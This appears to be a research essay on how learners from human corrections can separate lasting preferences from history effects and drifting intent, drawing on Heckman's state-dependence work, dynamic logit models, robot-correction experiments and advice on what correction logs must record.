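# Separating history effects from stable preferences in sequences of human corrections

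## The question and three explanations of repeated corrections

Many AI systems learn what a person wants from the changes that person makes to their output. A user edits an email that a writing assistant drafted, an owner pushes down a robot arm that is carrying a cup too high, or a programmer tells a coding agent to replace the wrong library with another one. A correction is a change to, or rejection of, what the system has just produced. The learner is the system that infers the person's wishes from corrections and adapts its later output. People often correct the same learner dozens of times, often in the same direction, and the meaning of these repeated corrections depends on what caused them.

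A user has an assistant draft her emails. The last five drafts were about two hundred words long, and she cut each one to about eighty. How long should the sixth draft be?

Three explanations fit the same log of five cuts. She may simply like short emails, in which case eighty words is the right length today and next month. Or the first cut may have led her to look for something to trim in each later draft, so that she would have sent the fifth as it stood had it come first. The five cuts would then be much weaker evidence of her taste than five independent cuts, and a longer draft might suit her fine on a fresh morning. Or her work may have changed. She has spent the week on quick replies to colleagues, and on Monday she goes back to explaining contracts to clients, so eighty words would be right only until then.

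Methods for learning from edits mostly assume something like the fixed liking for short emails. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) introduced PRELUDE, a framework in which latent preferences drive a user's edits and the assistant has to infer them. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) treat each edit as a random draw whose probabilities depend on the context (the prompt, the existing document, the user's calendar) and the draft in front of the user, but not on earlier edits. Given the same context and draft, a user who has just made nineteen cuts in a row is as likely to cut as one who has made none. The probabilities also don't change over time. Misra and colleagues do let the people who use the deployed system differ from those who supplied the logs, but differences between people are the one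 thing this sort of model handles well.

Products work in a similar way. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto memory" of notes that Claude writes from the user's corrections and preferences. Claude Code loads these notes at the start of every later conversation. They are context and do not bind the agent, but a hurried correction on Tuesday can still affect the output on Friday.

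This default is not unreasonable. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a study of personalisation across online platforms, followed 1,554 sustained strands of user interest and classed 77% of them as reinforced, meaning that the user kept coming back to the same category, and 13% as fading. But "reinforced" describes a pattern that has more than one possible cause. Someone who keeps returning to a category may have had a fixed taste for it all along, or may have a habit that grows stronger with each return. Sudden bursts of interest are even harder to interpret, since they can reflect a passing need or the start of something lasting.

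### Stable preference, history effect, changing intent

A stable preference is the part of a person's disposition to correct that stays the same throughout the record, so what counts as stable depends on the record's length. A liking for short emails that lasts a month would count as stable in a two-week log but not in a two-year one. People differ in their stable preferences, and the record does not show those differences directly. Econometricians call these differences heterogeneity.

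A history effect is a change in later corrections caused by having made an earlier one. The email user shows a history effect if she would have treated the second draft differently had she let the first one through, a situation nobody observed. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, called the same idea true state dependence, which exists when an otherwise identical person who had not gone through the experience would later behave differently.

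Changing intent, or drift, is a change over time in what the person wants that earlier corrections did not cause. Work on personalised agents often uses a broader definition. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), the user has a hidden preference state at each interaction, and "preference drift" means that this state can change at any time. This definition doesn't specify the cause, so it covers both a change caused by a deadline, which is drift in the narrower sense, and a change caused by cutting the first draft, which is a history effect even if it feels to the user like a change of mind.

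The line between changing intent and a history effect can be awkward to draw. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on the judgments of paid raters, who compare two outputs and mark the better one. The usual estimator treats each judgment as a noisy sample of one stable target preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes instead that a rater's preferences may shift with the rater's state, for example under sustained distress, so that the trained model learns an average over states. If the states vary independently around a stable preference, they only add noise, which more labels reduce. If working conditions keep shifting raters' preferences in the same direction, more labels don't help. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data yet. Under the definitions used here, strain from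 a rater's life outside work is changing intent. Strain from reading upsetting outputs is also changing intent, strictly speaking, because only an effect of the act of rejecting outputs counts as a history effect.

### Heckman's four urns

Statisticians and econometricians studied this problem long before people were correcting chatbots. People who have had an accident are more likely to have another, and people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. According to Heckman, systematic work on the problem began in the 1940s with studies of accident proneness. In 1951, Bates and Neyman showed that counts of accidents across a population are not enough to determine why past accidents predict future ones, which requires each individual's history.

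The answer matters for policy. Heckman's example is a dispute over unemployment in which both sides could cite the same repeated spells as evidence. Phelps had argued that short-term measures against unemployment also lower it in the long run, because people who keep their jobs keep gaining experience. Cripps and Tarling argued that such measures have no long-term effect, because some people are simply more prone to unemployment and a spell without work does not affect later ones.

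Heckman illustrated the possibilities by imagining that each person has an urn of red and black balls and draws one ball at every step. A red ball means that the event happens, which here means that the user corrects the draft. A black ball means that she accepts it.

- **Identical urns.** Everybody has the same mix and puts the ball back after each draw. Past draws carry no information about future ones.
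- **Urns that differ but never change.** Each person has a mix of her own and puts the ball back. Her past draws help an observer guess which urn she has, so a history of reds predicts more reds, although drawing red does nothing to the urn.
- **Urns that the draws alter.** Everybody starts with the same mix, but whoever draws red adds more red balls. Now a red draw really does make the next one likelier.
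- **Urns that change at random, whatever the draw.** Everybody starts with the same mix. After each draw, red or black, somebody throws out a random handful of balls and replaces them from a much larger urn. Past draws are informative for a while, and the information wears off as the balls turn over.

The urns that differ but stay constant correspond to stable preferences. The urns that gain red balls after each red draw correspond to history effects, and the randomly refilled urns correspond to changing intent. Identical urns are the baseline, where there is nothing to explain. Heckman also describes a variant in which drawing a single black ball removes all the red balls added during the latest run of red draws. That would fit a user whose urge to trim ends the first time she accepts a draft without trimming it.

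The contents change over time both in the urns that gain red balls after a red draw and in those refilled at random, but Heckman stresses that only in the first does the change depend on the draw. He calls this true state dependence, as opposed to spurious state dependence, where past and future draws are related only because some unmeasured trait persists. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) draws the same contrast between "true dynamics" and "spurious dynamics". The pattern in the spurious case is real and can be used for forecasting, but it isn't evidence that one correction brought about the next. Stable preferences and slowly changing intent both produce spurious dependence in this sense.

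### A working model

A single equation can hold all of this. Write c(t) = 1 if the user corrects at step t and c(t) = 0 if she accepts. Then

log-odds of correcting at step t = a + b·x(t) + γ·c(t−1) + u(t)

The constant a differs from user to user and represents each user's stable preference. The task features x(t) describe the draft and the occasion (how long the draft is, who will read it), and b measures how much they matter. The term γ·c(t−1) adds γ if the user corrected the previous draft and nothing if she accepted it, so γ is the size of the history effect. A negative γ would mean one correction makes the next less likely. The last term, u(t), represents changing intent and drifts over time independently of the other terms.

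Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A probability of 0.8 has odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39, and 0.2 has log-odds of −1.39. The scale runs from minus to plus infinity, so one can add terms without producing a probability above one. On this scale, the same gamma changes the probability of a correction by different amounts for different users. A gamma of 1.51 multiplies the odds by about 4.5, which raises one user's probability from 0.32 to 0.68 but raises that of a user who hardly ever corrects only from 0.05 to 0.19.

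Without the drifting term, this is the dynamic logit model, the standard tool for yes-or-no choices that the same people make repeatedly. *Approximate conditional inference for panel logit models* gives the usual reading, in which the term for the previous response represents true state dependence and the personal constant represents heterogeneity. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (Dano, Honoré and Weidner, 2026) uses a version for more than two options and puts no restriction on how the personal constants vary across people or relate to each person's first recorded choice. Heckman's own equation is more general in a different way. It lets every past event count, with weights that can fade, and lets the unmeasured part of a person's disposition be correlated over time, so each of the four urns is a special case.

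The working model is cruder than real editing, but it is enough to show the difficulty. It has one step of memory and codes every correction as 1, whether the correction changes a comma or rewrites a page.

### Three populations with the same table

Three hypothetical populations of users receive comparable drafts from an assistant that does not yet adapt. In each population, users correct half of all drafts.

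**Population A** has stable differences only. Half the users correct with probability 0.8 at every step and the other half with probability 0.2. In the working model, a is 1.39 or −1.39, and gamma and u are zero.

**Population B** has only a history effect. Every user corrects with probability 0.68 after a correction and 0.32 after an acceptance. Here a is −0.75, gamma is 1.51 and u is zero.

**Population C** has only changing intent. All users are identical in the long run, but each switches between a fussy mood, in which she corrects with probability 0.9, and an easygoing mood, in which she corrects with probability 0.1. At each step she keeps her current mood with probability 0.78125, whether or not she corrected the draft. Both a and gamma are zero, and u switches between 2.20 and −2.20.

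Suppose an analyst pools the users of one population and counts how often one correction follows another. For population B, this rate is 0.68 by construction.

In population A, a user who has just corrected has a 0.8 chance of being a frequent corrector, so the chance that she corrects again is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

In population C, a user who has just corrected was in the fussy mood with probability 0.9. Allowing for a possible switch, she is in it now with probability 0.9 × 0.78125 + 0.1 × 0.21875 = 0.725. She therefore corrects with probability 0.725 × 0.9 + 0.275 × 0.1 = 0.68 again.

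The same arithmetic gives a correction probability of 0.32 after an acceptance in all three populations. An analyst who fits the working model with a common constant and no drift subtracts the log-odds of 0.32 (−0.754) from the log-odds of 0.68 (0.754) and reports a gamma of 1.51 for each population. That estimate is correct for B, but the true gamma is zero in A and C.

If the assistant gets one draft so right that a user who would have corrected it accepts it, her chance of correcting the next draft falls from 0.68 to 0.32 in population B. In A and C it stays at 0.68, because correcting one draft has no effect on whether she corrects the next. Phelps disagreed with Cripps and Tarling about the same issue on a larger scale.

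Errors of this size occur in real data. Dano and colleagues studied 47,933 soft-drink purchases by 8,100 American households in 2019. After buying cola, households chose it again on their next purchase 66% of the time. A model without hidden differences in taste put the gamma for cola at about 1.52, while an estimator that cancels out each household's lasting tastes put it at 0.14. Their model has no drifting term, so some of the 0.14 could reflect tastes that changed during the year. Heckman found a similar overstatement in the employment of married women aged 45 to 59. He estimated the effect of recent work on current work at 1.46 when he ignored heterogeneity and 0.136 in his most general model, about a tenfold difference. (These are coefficients from a probit model, which is closely related to the logit but uses a different scale.) In the version he tentatively preferred, the effect is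 nearly twice as large as 0.136, so the overstatement is closer to fivefold.

### What longer records add

A quantity is identified if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Gamma is not identified from one-step tables without further assumptions, because a billion users from population A would give the same 0.68 and 0.32 as a billion from population B.

How much persistence is attributed to lasting differences between people depends heavily on the assumptions. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (de Paula and Tamer, 2026) studies people who each have a stable probability of making some choice and who choose afresh every time, exactly as in population A. A single period identifies only the average probability. Two periods also identify how much people differ, because under these assumptions the covariance between a person's two choices equals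 the variance of the probabilities across people. Both are 0.09 in population A. The covariance is also 0.09 in B and C, but every user there has the same long-run probability, so the variance across people is zero. Applying the formula to B or C would attribute all the persistence to lasting differences that don't exist. De Paula and Tamer note that state dependence, serially correlated choices and changing types would all be mistaken for stable heterogeneity. They also note that any finite record is consistent with each person's whole sequence of choices having been fixed in advance. No amount of data rules that out without some restriction on how choices relate over time.

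Longer strings of corrections do separate the three populations, provided the analyst is willing to assume that one of the three descriptions is right.

| Chance of a correction | A: stable differences | B: history effect | C: changing intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one correction | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| After two corrections | 0.765 | 0.68 | 0.707 |
| After ten corrections | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
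| After an acceptance, then a correction | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.623 |
| Two steps after a correction, whatever came between | 0.68 | 0.565 | 0.601 |
| Ten steps after a correction, whatever came between | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In population A, each further correction makes it more likely that the user is a frequent corrector, so the chance of another correction rises towards 0.8, and a correction from ten drafts ago is as informative as the latest one. In B, the chance depends only on whether the user corrected the latest draft. In C, a second correction makes it more likely that the user is in the fussy mood, but moods change, so the chance levels off at about 0.71 and older corrections become less informative.

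When people differ only in stable ways, as in population A, the probability of a sequence depends on how many corrections it contains, not on their order. The sequences correct-correct-accept and correct-accept-correct each have probability 0.08 in A, but their probabilities are 0.109 and 0.051 in B and 0.100 and 0.060 in C. An analyst who finds that order affects probability can therefore reject the explanation that people differ only in stable ways. As de Paula and Tamer warn, this does not by itself distinguish state dependence from serial correlation or changing types.

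Telling B from C is harder. After two corrections, the values to distinguish are 0.68 and 0.707, and it takes roughly 1,200 independent occasions of that kind for the difference to reach two standard errors. Users who accepted one draft and then corrected the next are more informative, because the values are then 0.68 and 0.623 and about 270 occasions are enough. Both sample sizes rest on the optimistic assumption that everyone in the record belongs to the same pure type.

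In Heckman's data, the unmeasured part of a woman's disposition to work had a correlation of about 0.92 from one year to the next and 0.85 across two years. This is roughly what randomly refilled urns would produce, and a poor fit for urns that never change. Heckman also found some evidence that recent work experience had a real effect for the older women, but none for women aged 30 to 44. So the same record can contain both drift and a history effect, and modeling one incorrectly distorts the estimate of the other. For example, when a model that gives each user in Population C a personal constant but omits the drifting term is fitted to very long records, the constants all come out equal and gamma comes out at 1.51.

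## How one correction affects the next

The working model combines every influence of an earlier correction into a single number, gamma, but one correction can affect the next in several ways, which leave different traces in a record. Corrections can also look connected because of the items themselves. A user may be harsher on the third draft of the day because the first two were excellent, whether or not she changed them. This is an order effect, a change in later judgments caused by the items a person saw earlier. It isn't a history effect, because corrections don't cause it. Under the definitions above, it belongs with changing intent, although its cause, unlike a change of job, can appear in the record.

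### One fix creates the next fault

A correction can create a new problem that the person then has to fix. Someone who deletes a paragraph from a report may have to rewrite a later sentence that refers to it. She makes the second edit only because she made the first, although what she wants from the report has not changed.

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) studies how one physical correction can make another necessary. In one example, two robot arms are carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet part of the table. The person wants the bag on a dry part and doesn't want the arms to squeeze or stretch it, but she can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm in the right direction brings the two arms closer together and squeezes the bag, so she then has to push the second arm to restore the bag's shape.

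Earlier methods assumed that corrections are conditionally independent, meaning that once the learner knows what the person wants, her previous corrections say nothing more about her next one. The probability of a sequence is then a simple product:

P(ξ₁, …, ξ_K | θ) = P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξ_K | θ)

Here θ stands for what the person wants (how much she cares about the destination, the bag's shape and so on), and ξᵢ is the path the robot would follow after correction i. Each factor also depends on the robot's path just before the correction. A learner using this formula treats the first push as direct evidence of what the person wants, so it infers that she doesn't mind a squeezed bag.

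Li and colleagues replaced the product with a score for the whole sequence:

D = Σ αᴷ⁻ⁱ R(ξᵢ, θ) − λ Σ ‖aᵢ‖²

R(ξᵢ, θ) is how good the path after correction i is for someone who wants θ. The factor α discounts older paths and leaves the latest one at full weight. The second sum measures effort, where aᵢ is the force of push i and λ sets how much effort matters. The probability of the sequence is proportional to exp(D). To normalise it, the method divides by exp(D) for the best sequence that someone who wants θ could have produced. A sequence therefore supports θ if its D is close to that of the best sequence.

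The two calculations give different results in the following example, which uses invented numbers. The first push puts the bag on course for the right place, which is worth 2 points after each step, but it also squeezes the bag. The second push restores the bag's shape. Each push subtracts 0.5 points for effort, and there is no discounting. The learner must choose between two hypotheses, that the person loses 2.5 points when the bag is squeezed or that she loses none.

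If shape matters, the first push on its own scores 2 − 2.5 − 0.5 = −1, which is worse than leaving the bag alone (0), so its relative likelihood is exp(−1), or 0.37. If shape doesn't matter, the first push is ideal but the second loses half a point, which gives a relative likelihood of exp(−0.5), or 0.61. Judged together, the two pushes are the best plan for someone who cares about shape, but they still lose half a point for someone who doesn't.

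| | Likelihood if shape matters | Likelihood if it doesn't | Belief that shape matters, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes judged separately | 0.37 | 0.61 | 38% |
| Pushes judged together | 1.00 | 0.61 | 62% |

Li and colleagues tested the real version with nine participants, who each corrected the robots in five episodes. The learner picked the person's objective from three candidates. It was right 82.2% of the time when it used the whole sequence, 31.1% when it treated corrections as independent and 53.3% when it used only the final path. Treating corrections as independent was about as accurate as guessing, which would have been right 33% of the time. The final path was a poor indicator of the objective because participants could never fix everything at once. In a simulated navigation task with 15 other participants, using the final path worked about as well as using the sequence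 with one robot to correct, but much worse with two.

The experimenters assigned the objective and kept it fixed, so the dependence between pushes can't have come from changing preferences. They also told participants to correct as well as possible with as little effort as possible, which is close to what the model assumes. People pursuing their own aims may fit that assumption less well. Some may also plan several corrections ahead, which calls for a different kind of model.

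Strictly speaking, this is a history effect, because there would have been no reason for the second push without the first. But the first push affects the second only by changing the bag's shape. If the record includes the shape just before each push, the analyst can include it in the task features x(t), and gamma may then be zero. If the record lists only the pushes, the same behaviour produces a nonzero gamma that looks like a habit. An assistant that adapts can create the same pattern across tasks. For example, one cut by the user leads it to write the next email too tersely, and the user has to add the greeting back.

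In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) found a similar dependence that seems to come from human imprecision. Their model assumes that people prefer small improvements, so it penalises the squared distance between each corrected path and the one before. Ten people taught a robot arm three tasks with assigned objectives, and the learner estimated those objectives more accurately when it allowed corrections to build on one another. Hoegerman and Losey had the impression that users were often fixing errors in their previous correction, but didn't measure this directly.

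More recent research on robot corrections has mostly tried to get more information from each correction. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) treats when a person steps in as a clue to her goal. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people to learn from both the correction itself and the robot's behaviour just before it. The method assumes that the person's approval of the robot's behaviour falls as the intervention approaches, either steadily or after a peak. It doesn't model how one correction leads to another.

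### Judges calibrate as they go

People often can't tell whether something is long, good or careless until they have seen a few others. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied this by showing online workers circles of different sizes, one at a time. The workers placed each circle in one of ten bands, from the smallest tenth of the set to the largest, and couldn't go back. In one experiment, 240 workers judged five circles, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. Every circle therefore appeared equally often in every position, so differences in a circle's average score between positions can't be due to its size.

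The two smallest circles received lower scores the later they appeared, and the largest received somewhat higher ones. Workers apparently avoided the ends of the scale at first, in case a more extreme circle was still to come, and used more of the scale as they learned the range of sizes.

A second experiment measured contrast. All 50 workers ended with the same five large circles, but half had started with five small circles and half with the five large ones. On a ten-point scale, workers rated the final circles 8.99 on average after small circles and 6.78 after large ones.

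Wang and Pananjady's simplest model gives the item in position t a score of r/(t + 1), where r is its rank among the items so far, counting from the smallest. The first item always scores 1/2, because there is nothing to compare it with. Suppose people score five circles by size, and the circles arrive in the order smallest, third smallest, fourth smallest, largest, second smallest. The last circle ranks second of five, so it scores 2/6, which is less than the smallest circle's 1/2. The model predicts that people will score these two circles in the wrong order. Of the 50 workers who saw this sequence, 25 correctly remembered afterwards that the last circle was bigger than the first, but 16 of those 25 had given the last circle the lower score.

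This isn't necessarily a mistake. Wang and Pananjady prove that the rule minimises expected squared error for a judge who starts without knowing the range and must commit to each score immediately. They also told the workers to judge relative to the set, which encourages calibration. Somebody who has been writing emails for twenty years already has a scale, so the effect should be weaker for her than for the workers, and strongest when she first sees an unfamiliar kind of output.

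*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people who graded language model outputs changed their criteria as they saw more of them, which the paper calls criteria drift. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes but raised the question of whether they were genuine or just responses to the particular outputs people saw. The difference matters to a learner because a user who starts caring about headings after seeing three drafts with bad ones may have discovered a lasting preference, or she may stop caring once the bad headings are gone.

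The model in the circle experiments represents an order effect, since it uses the sizes of earlier circles but not the scores that the worker gave them. But the workers scored every circle they saw, so the experiments can't rule out that the act of scoring also influenced later scores. Wang and Pananjady mention adding earlier scores to the model as a possible extension.

Their survey of older research includes better candidates for a strict history effect. In court decisions and loan reviews, each decision tends to go against the one before. Interviewers who have been generous to earlier applicants grade later ones more harshly to compensate. If a user feels she has let too much through and starts correcting more, her earlier decisions are influencing her next one. This gives a negative gamma in the working model.

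### Standards follow the learner's track record

A learner usually changes as people correct it, and people may judge the same behaviour differently depending on what they have come to expect. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this "model dependency". The evidence for it varies a good deal in quality.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants rated each step from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). They were told in advance that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", and were shown an example. For two rounds, the bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. After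 that, every dog took the detour.

People with a bad dog gave the first step of the detour an average of +9.8, while people with an alright dog gave it −18.3 and people with a good dog gave it −10.8. The step and the goal were the same in all three cases, and only the dog's reputation and past behaviour differed.

MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the advantage function from reinforcement learning, in which a learner improves by trial and error. The advantage of an action is its expected value minus the expected value of what the learner currently tends to do. If crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10, the detour deserves feedback of +6 when the dog always crosses the green squares and −4 when it always takes the shortest route. Praise for a good action also fades to zero as the learner adopts it. Researchers had already noticed that trainers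 give less feedback over time, but MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the trainers' tiredness would explain that too.

The advantage function doesn't explain the ratings of the alright dog, though. Repeating its usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet participants who rated this dog punished the detour. They had already rated it twice and may have been losing patience with a dog that hadn't responded, in which case their own earlier feedback affected their later ratings. The experiment can't separate the effect of rating the earlier rounds from the effect of watching them, because every participant did both.

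The strongest evidence comes from a study of actual corrections. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. The robot was on course to succeed in 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the other half. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed a script. The researchers also varied how easily participants could tell from the robot's movements what it was going to do.

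They expected people to trust the competent robot and leave it alone. The opposite happened:

| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 9.8% | 2.0% |

People also stepped in earlier with the competent robot, except when its movements disguised where it was going. When the robots took the most efficient path, for example, people intervened with 14% of the journey remaining for the competent robot and 5% for the incompetent one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a high standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt.

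Fatigue seems unlikely to explain why people with the incompetent robot let more failures through. They may have been more tired, since the error rates imply that each of them made about 43 corrections, against about 20 for each person with the competent robot. But participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, and fatigue should produce the opposite pattern. The differences in missed and needless corrections also persisted when the researchers left out the first 32 attempts.

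Each combination of competence and movement style had only ten people. The timing analysis also treated every correction as independent, even though each person supplied dozens, so it overstates how certain the timing results are. The results for missed and needless corrections don't have this problem, because the researchers calculated one rate per person.

This complicates methods like Wang's that learn from the timing of interventions. An early intervention could mean that the person dislikes what the robot is doing, or merely that the robot has been doing well.

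Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, offer weaker evidence. They suggest that people reward a learning agent for exploring at first and later expect it to pursue the goal. They used recordings of 50 people who each gave a few minutes of continuous feedback on agents playing three computer games. When they mapped clips of the agents' behaviour by similarity, neighbouring clips often had very different ratings. They also picked out near-identical clips from moments far apart in a session and found that people had rated them differently.

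Inattention or random error would produce the same pattern. Evidence that standards shift over time would be that near-identical clips get more similar ratings when they are close together in time, but Ji and Chen don't report that comparison. Their evidence is indirect. Their method compares ratings only within windows of about five seconds, on the assumption that standards hardly change in that time, and agents learned less well without the windows. That fits shifting standards but doesn't show what causes the shifts.

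In both the dog and the robot-arm experiments, the learner's behaviour was scripted, so participants' feedback couldn't change it. Most of what these experiments show is therefore an order effect. In a real deployment, corrections improve the learner, the improvement raises expectations, and higher expectations bring more corrections. The first correction then helps cause later ones through its effect on the learner, which makes this a history effect. For this reason, a user whose assistant has improved may keep correcting it at the same rate, but for clumsy sentences instead of wrong facts.

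### Context and strain

Some influences build up over a session or come from outside the task. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators scored 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them rescored 250 of the texts. One said afterwards that a run of subjective texts might have led them to look for signs of objectivity in the next one and score it lower. This is the same kind of contrast as with the circles, but the evidence is one person's recollection. An annotator also thought that working at home might have produced different scores from working in a laboratory.

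The scores are hard to interpret because Gailit and colleagues chose 220 of the 250 texts for sharp disagreement in the original scores. The two annotators' new scores correlated only moderately with their own old ones (0.58 and 0.42) but more strongly with each other (0.68). Texts selected for extreme disagreement will usually show less of it the second time, even if nothing about the annotators has changed. Each annotator had seen the texts in a random order, so the records could be used to test properly whether the previous text affects the score.

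*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows a different pattern. Two annotators judged whether examples of antithesis in research papers, such as sentences built around "rather than", were annoying. They saw the examples in random order, with hidden repeats. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day, but stayed flat within each batch. If each label had made the next "annoying" label more likely, the rate should also have risen within a batch. A change between the two days fits better. The researchers analysed the first batch before the second was labelled, and knowing about that analysis could have influenced the annotator.

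Strain is the most speculative route, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis about distressed raters is still untested. They describe two ways strain could affect preference labels. Raters may carry it over from other work, such as labelling violent material for a safety team, or it may build up while they compare outputs about abuse or self-harm. In the first case, a rater's labels should shift after such assignments. In the second, they should shift within a session as the share of upsetting prompts rises. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters will increasingly favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

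In one illustration with assumed numbers, strain affects 20% of labels and raises the chance of preferring a certain kind of reply by 15 percentage points, which moves the overall average by 3 points. The evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. The hypothesis that strain affects labels would lose support if labels stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topic, model version and instructions.

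### The routes side by side

The table includes tiredness because it could also explain several of the findings, although none of these studies isolates it. For entries labelled "order effect", the record has to include what the person saw as well as what she corrected.

| Route | What it looks like in a record | What kind of effect it is |
|---|---|---|
| One fix creates the next fault | Bursts of corrections within a task, with later ones repairing side effects of earlier ones | History effect, running through the thing corrected; it should disappear once the analyst accounts for the state just before each correction |
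| Calibration to earlier items | Harsher judgments after good items and milder ones after bad items; cautious judgments at the start | Order effect |
| Compensating for earlier decisions | More corrections after a run of acceptances, even when the items are comparable | History effect, with a negative gamma |
| Standards that follow the track record | Earlier and more often needless corrections of a learner that rarely fails | Order effect if the learner's behaviour is scripted; history effect running through the learner if corrections improved it |
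| Tiredness | Corrections that taper off during a session and return after a break | History effect if correcting is what tires the person; otherwise neither |
| Strain from upsetting material | Judgments that shift as the recent share of such material rises | Order effect if the material is in the record; neither if the strain comes from other work |
| Place, day or outside events | A jump between sessions and a flat rate within them | Neither |

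## What a record of corrections must contain

A sequence of corrections and acceptances is enough for the one-step tables above, but it can't show whether a user cut the sixth email because she had cut the fifth or because the sixth was longer. The record also needs each email's length before editing, which can't be recovered later if the service didn't log it.

### The circumstances of each step

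The log should keep every output as the user saw it, including the ones she accepted. Otherwise the analyst can't fill in the task features x(t), and a second edit that repairs damage from the first will look like a habit. Earlier outputs also help the analyst test whether one cut leads to another, using reasoning that Keane and Sauer (2007) explain in *Implications of Classification Error for the Dynamics of Female Labor Supply*. Suppose Monday's draft was unusually long, which made a cut more likely. If one cut leads to another, the length of Monday's draft helps predict whether the user cuts Tuesday's, but it doesn't if she was just in a fussy mood all week. The test fails if Monday's draft directly affects how she sees Tuesday's, as earlier circles did for the workers who judged sizes.

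Corrections take several forms. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions of developers working with coding agents. The developers pushed back or interrupted in about half of all turns. Often they told the agent what was wrong, and it rewrote its own code. Comparing the agent's first version with the final file would show that the code changed, but not that the developer prompted the change.

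The log should also record what else the user could have done. Heckman points out that experience can change the constraints and prices a person faces as well as her preferences. If an editing panel stays open after the first edit, the next edit takes one click fewer. That is a history effect, but it reveals little about the user's taste in emails, and redesigning the panel would remove it. If a coding agent stops offering a library that the user has rejected, she can't reject it again, which lowers gamma regardless of what she thinks of the replacement.

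The record needs times and session breaks because the term c(t−1) treats a correction made ten seconds ago the same as one made last month. Without them, the analyst can't tell whether an effect fades with the number of drafts or with the hours that pass. The analyst also can't check whether corrections return after a break, as they should if tiredness suppressed them.

The version of the learner includes the underlying model, its instructions and any stored notes about the user. If an update on Monday makes drafts shorter, users will cut less from then on, and in a log without version numbers, this will look like a change in what they want. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50% within eight months. New users, new agents and new habits could each explain the rise, and checking these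 explanations requires a log that identifies both the person and the version.

### Unread drafts

When a log shows no correction, the user may have read the draft and liked it, or she may never have opened it. Misra and colleagues record an unedited output as an "empty edit" with a cost of zero, the best possible score. By contrast, *Offloading Score* (2026), which codes how people rely on AI, lets coders choose "apply" over "reject" only if they can see a specific connection between the AI's suggestion and what the user did next. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) labels output that people appear to use without edits or questions as "direct use", but has a separate label for conversations where this is unclear.

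Two small examples show how treating silence as approval distorts the estimate of gamma. In the first, users correct half of the drafts they read, regardless of what they did before, so the true gamma is zero. They read half of all drafts, but each user repeats her last choice, to read or to ignore, with probability 0.9. A correction shows that she read the draft, so the chance that she corrects the next one is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. After a draft with no correction, which she may not have read, the chance is only 0.183. The analyst therefore estimates gamma at 1.29 instead of zero.

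In the second example, users behave as in population B, with a true gamma of 1.51, but each user ignores a random half of their drafts. Ignoring a draft has the same effect on the next step as accepting it. In the log, the correction rate is now 0.34 after a correction and 0.16 otherwise, so the estimated gamma falls to 0.99.

In both examples, the analyst gets the right answer by predicting corrections only for drafts that the user read. But this can hide a real effect. If the email user's first cut led her to read later drafts more often or more carefully, that change in reading is part of the history effect, and the analyst has to model reading as an outcome too.

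An explicit acceptance is better evidence than silence, but people sometimes accept without looking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably for harmless commands, but Anthropic also suggests that reviewing them can become habitual. The meaning of silence can also change over the course of a record. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users more often let the agent work without step-by-step approval, yet interrupt it more often. The record should therefore show whether automatic approval was on.

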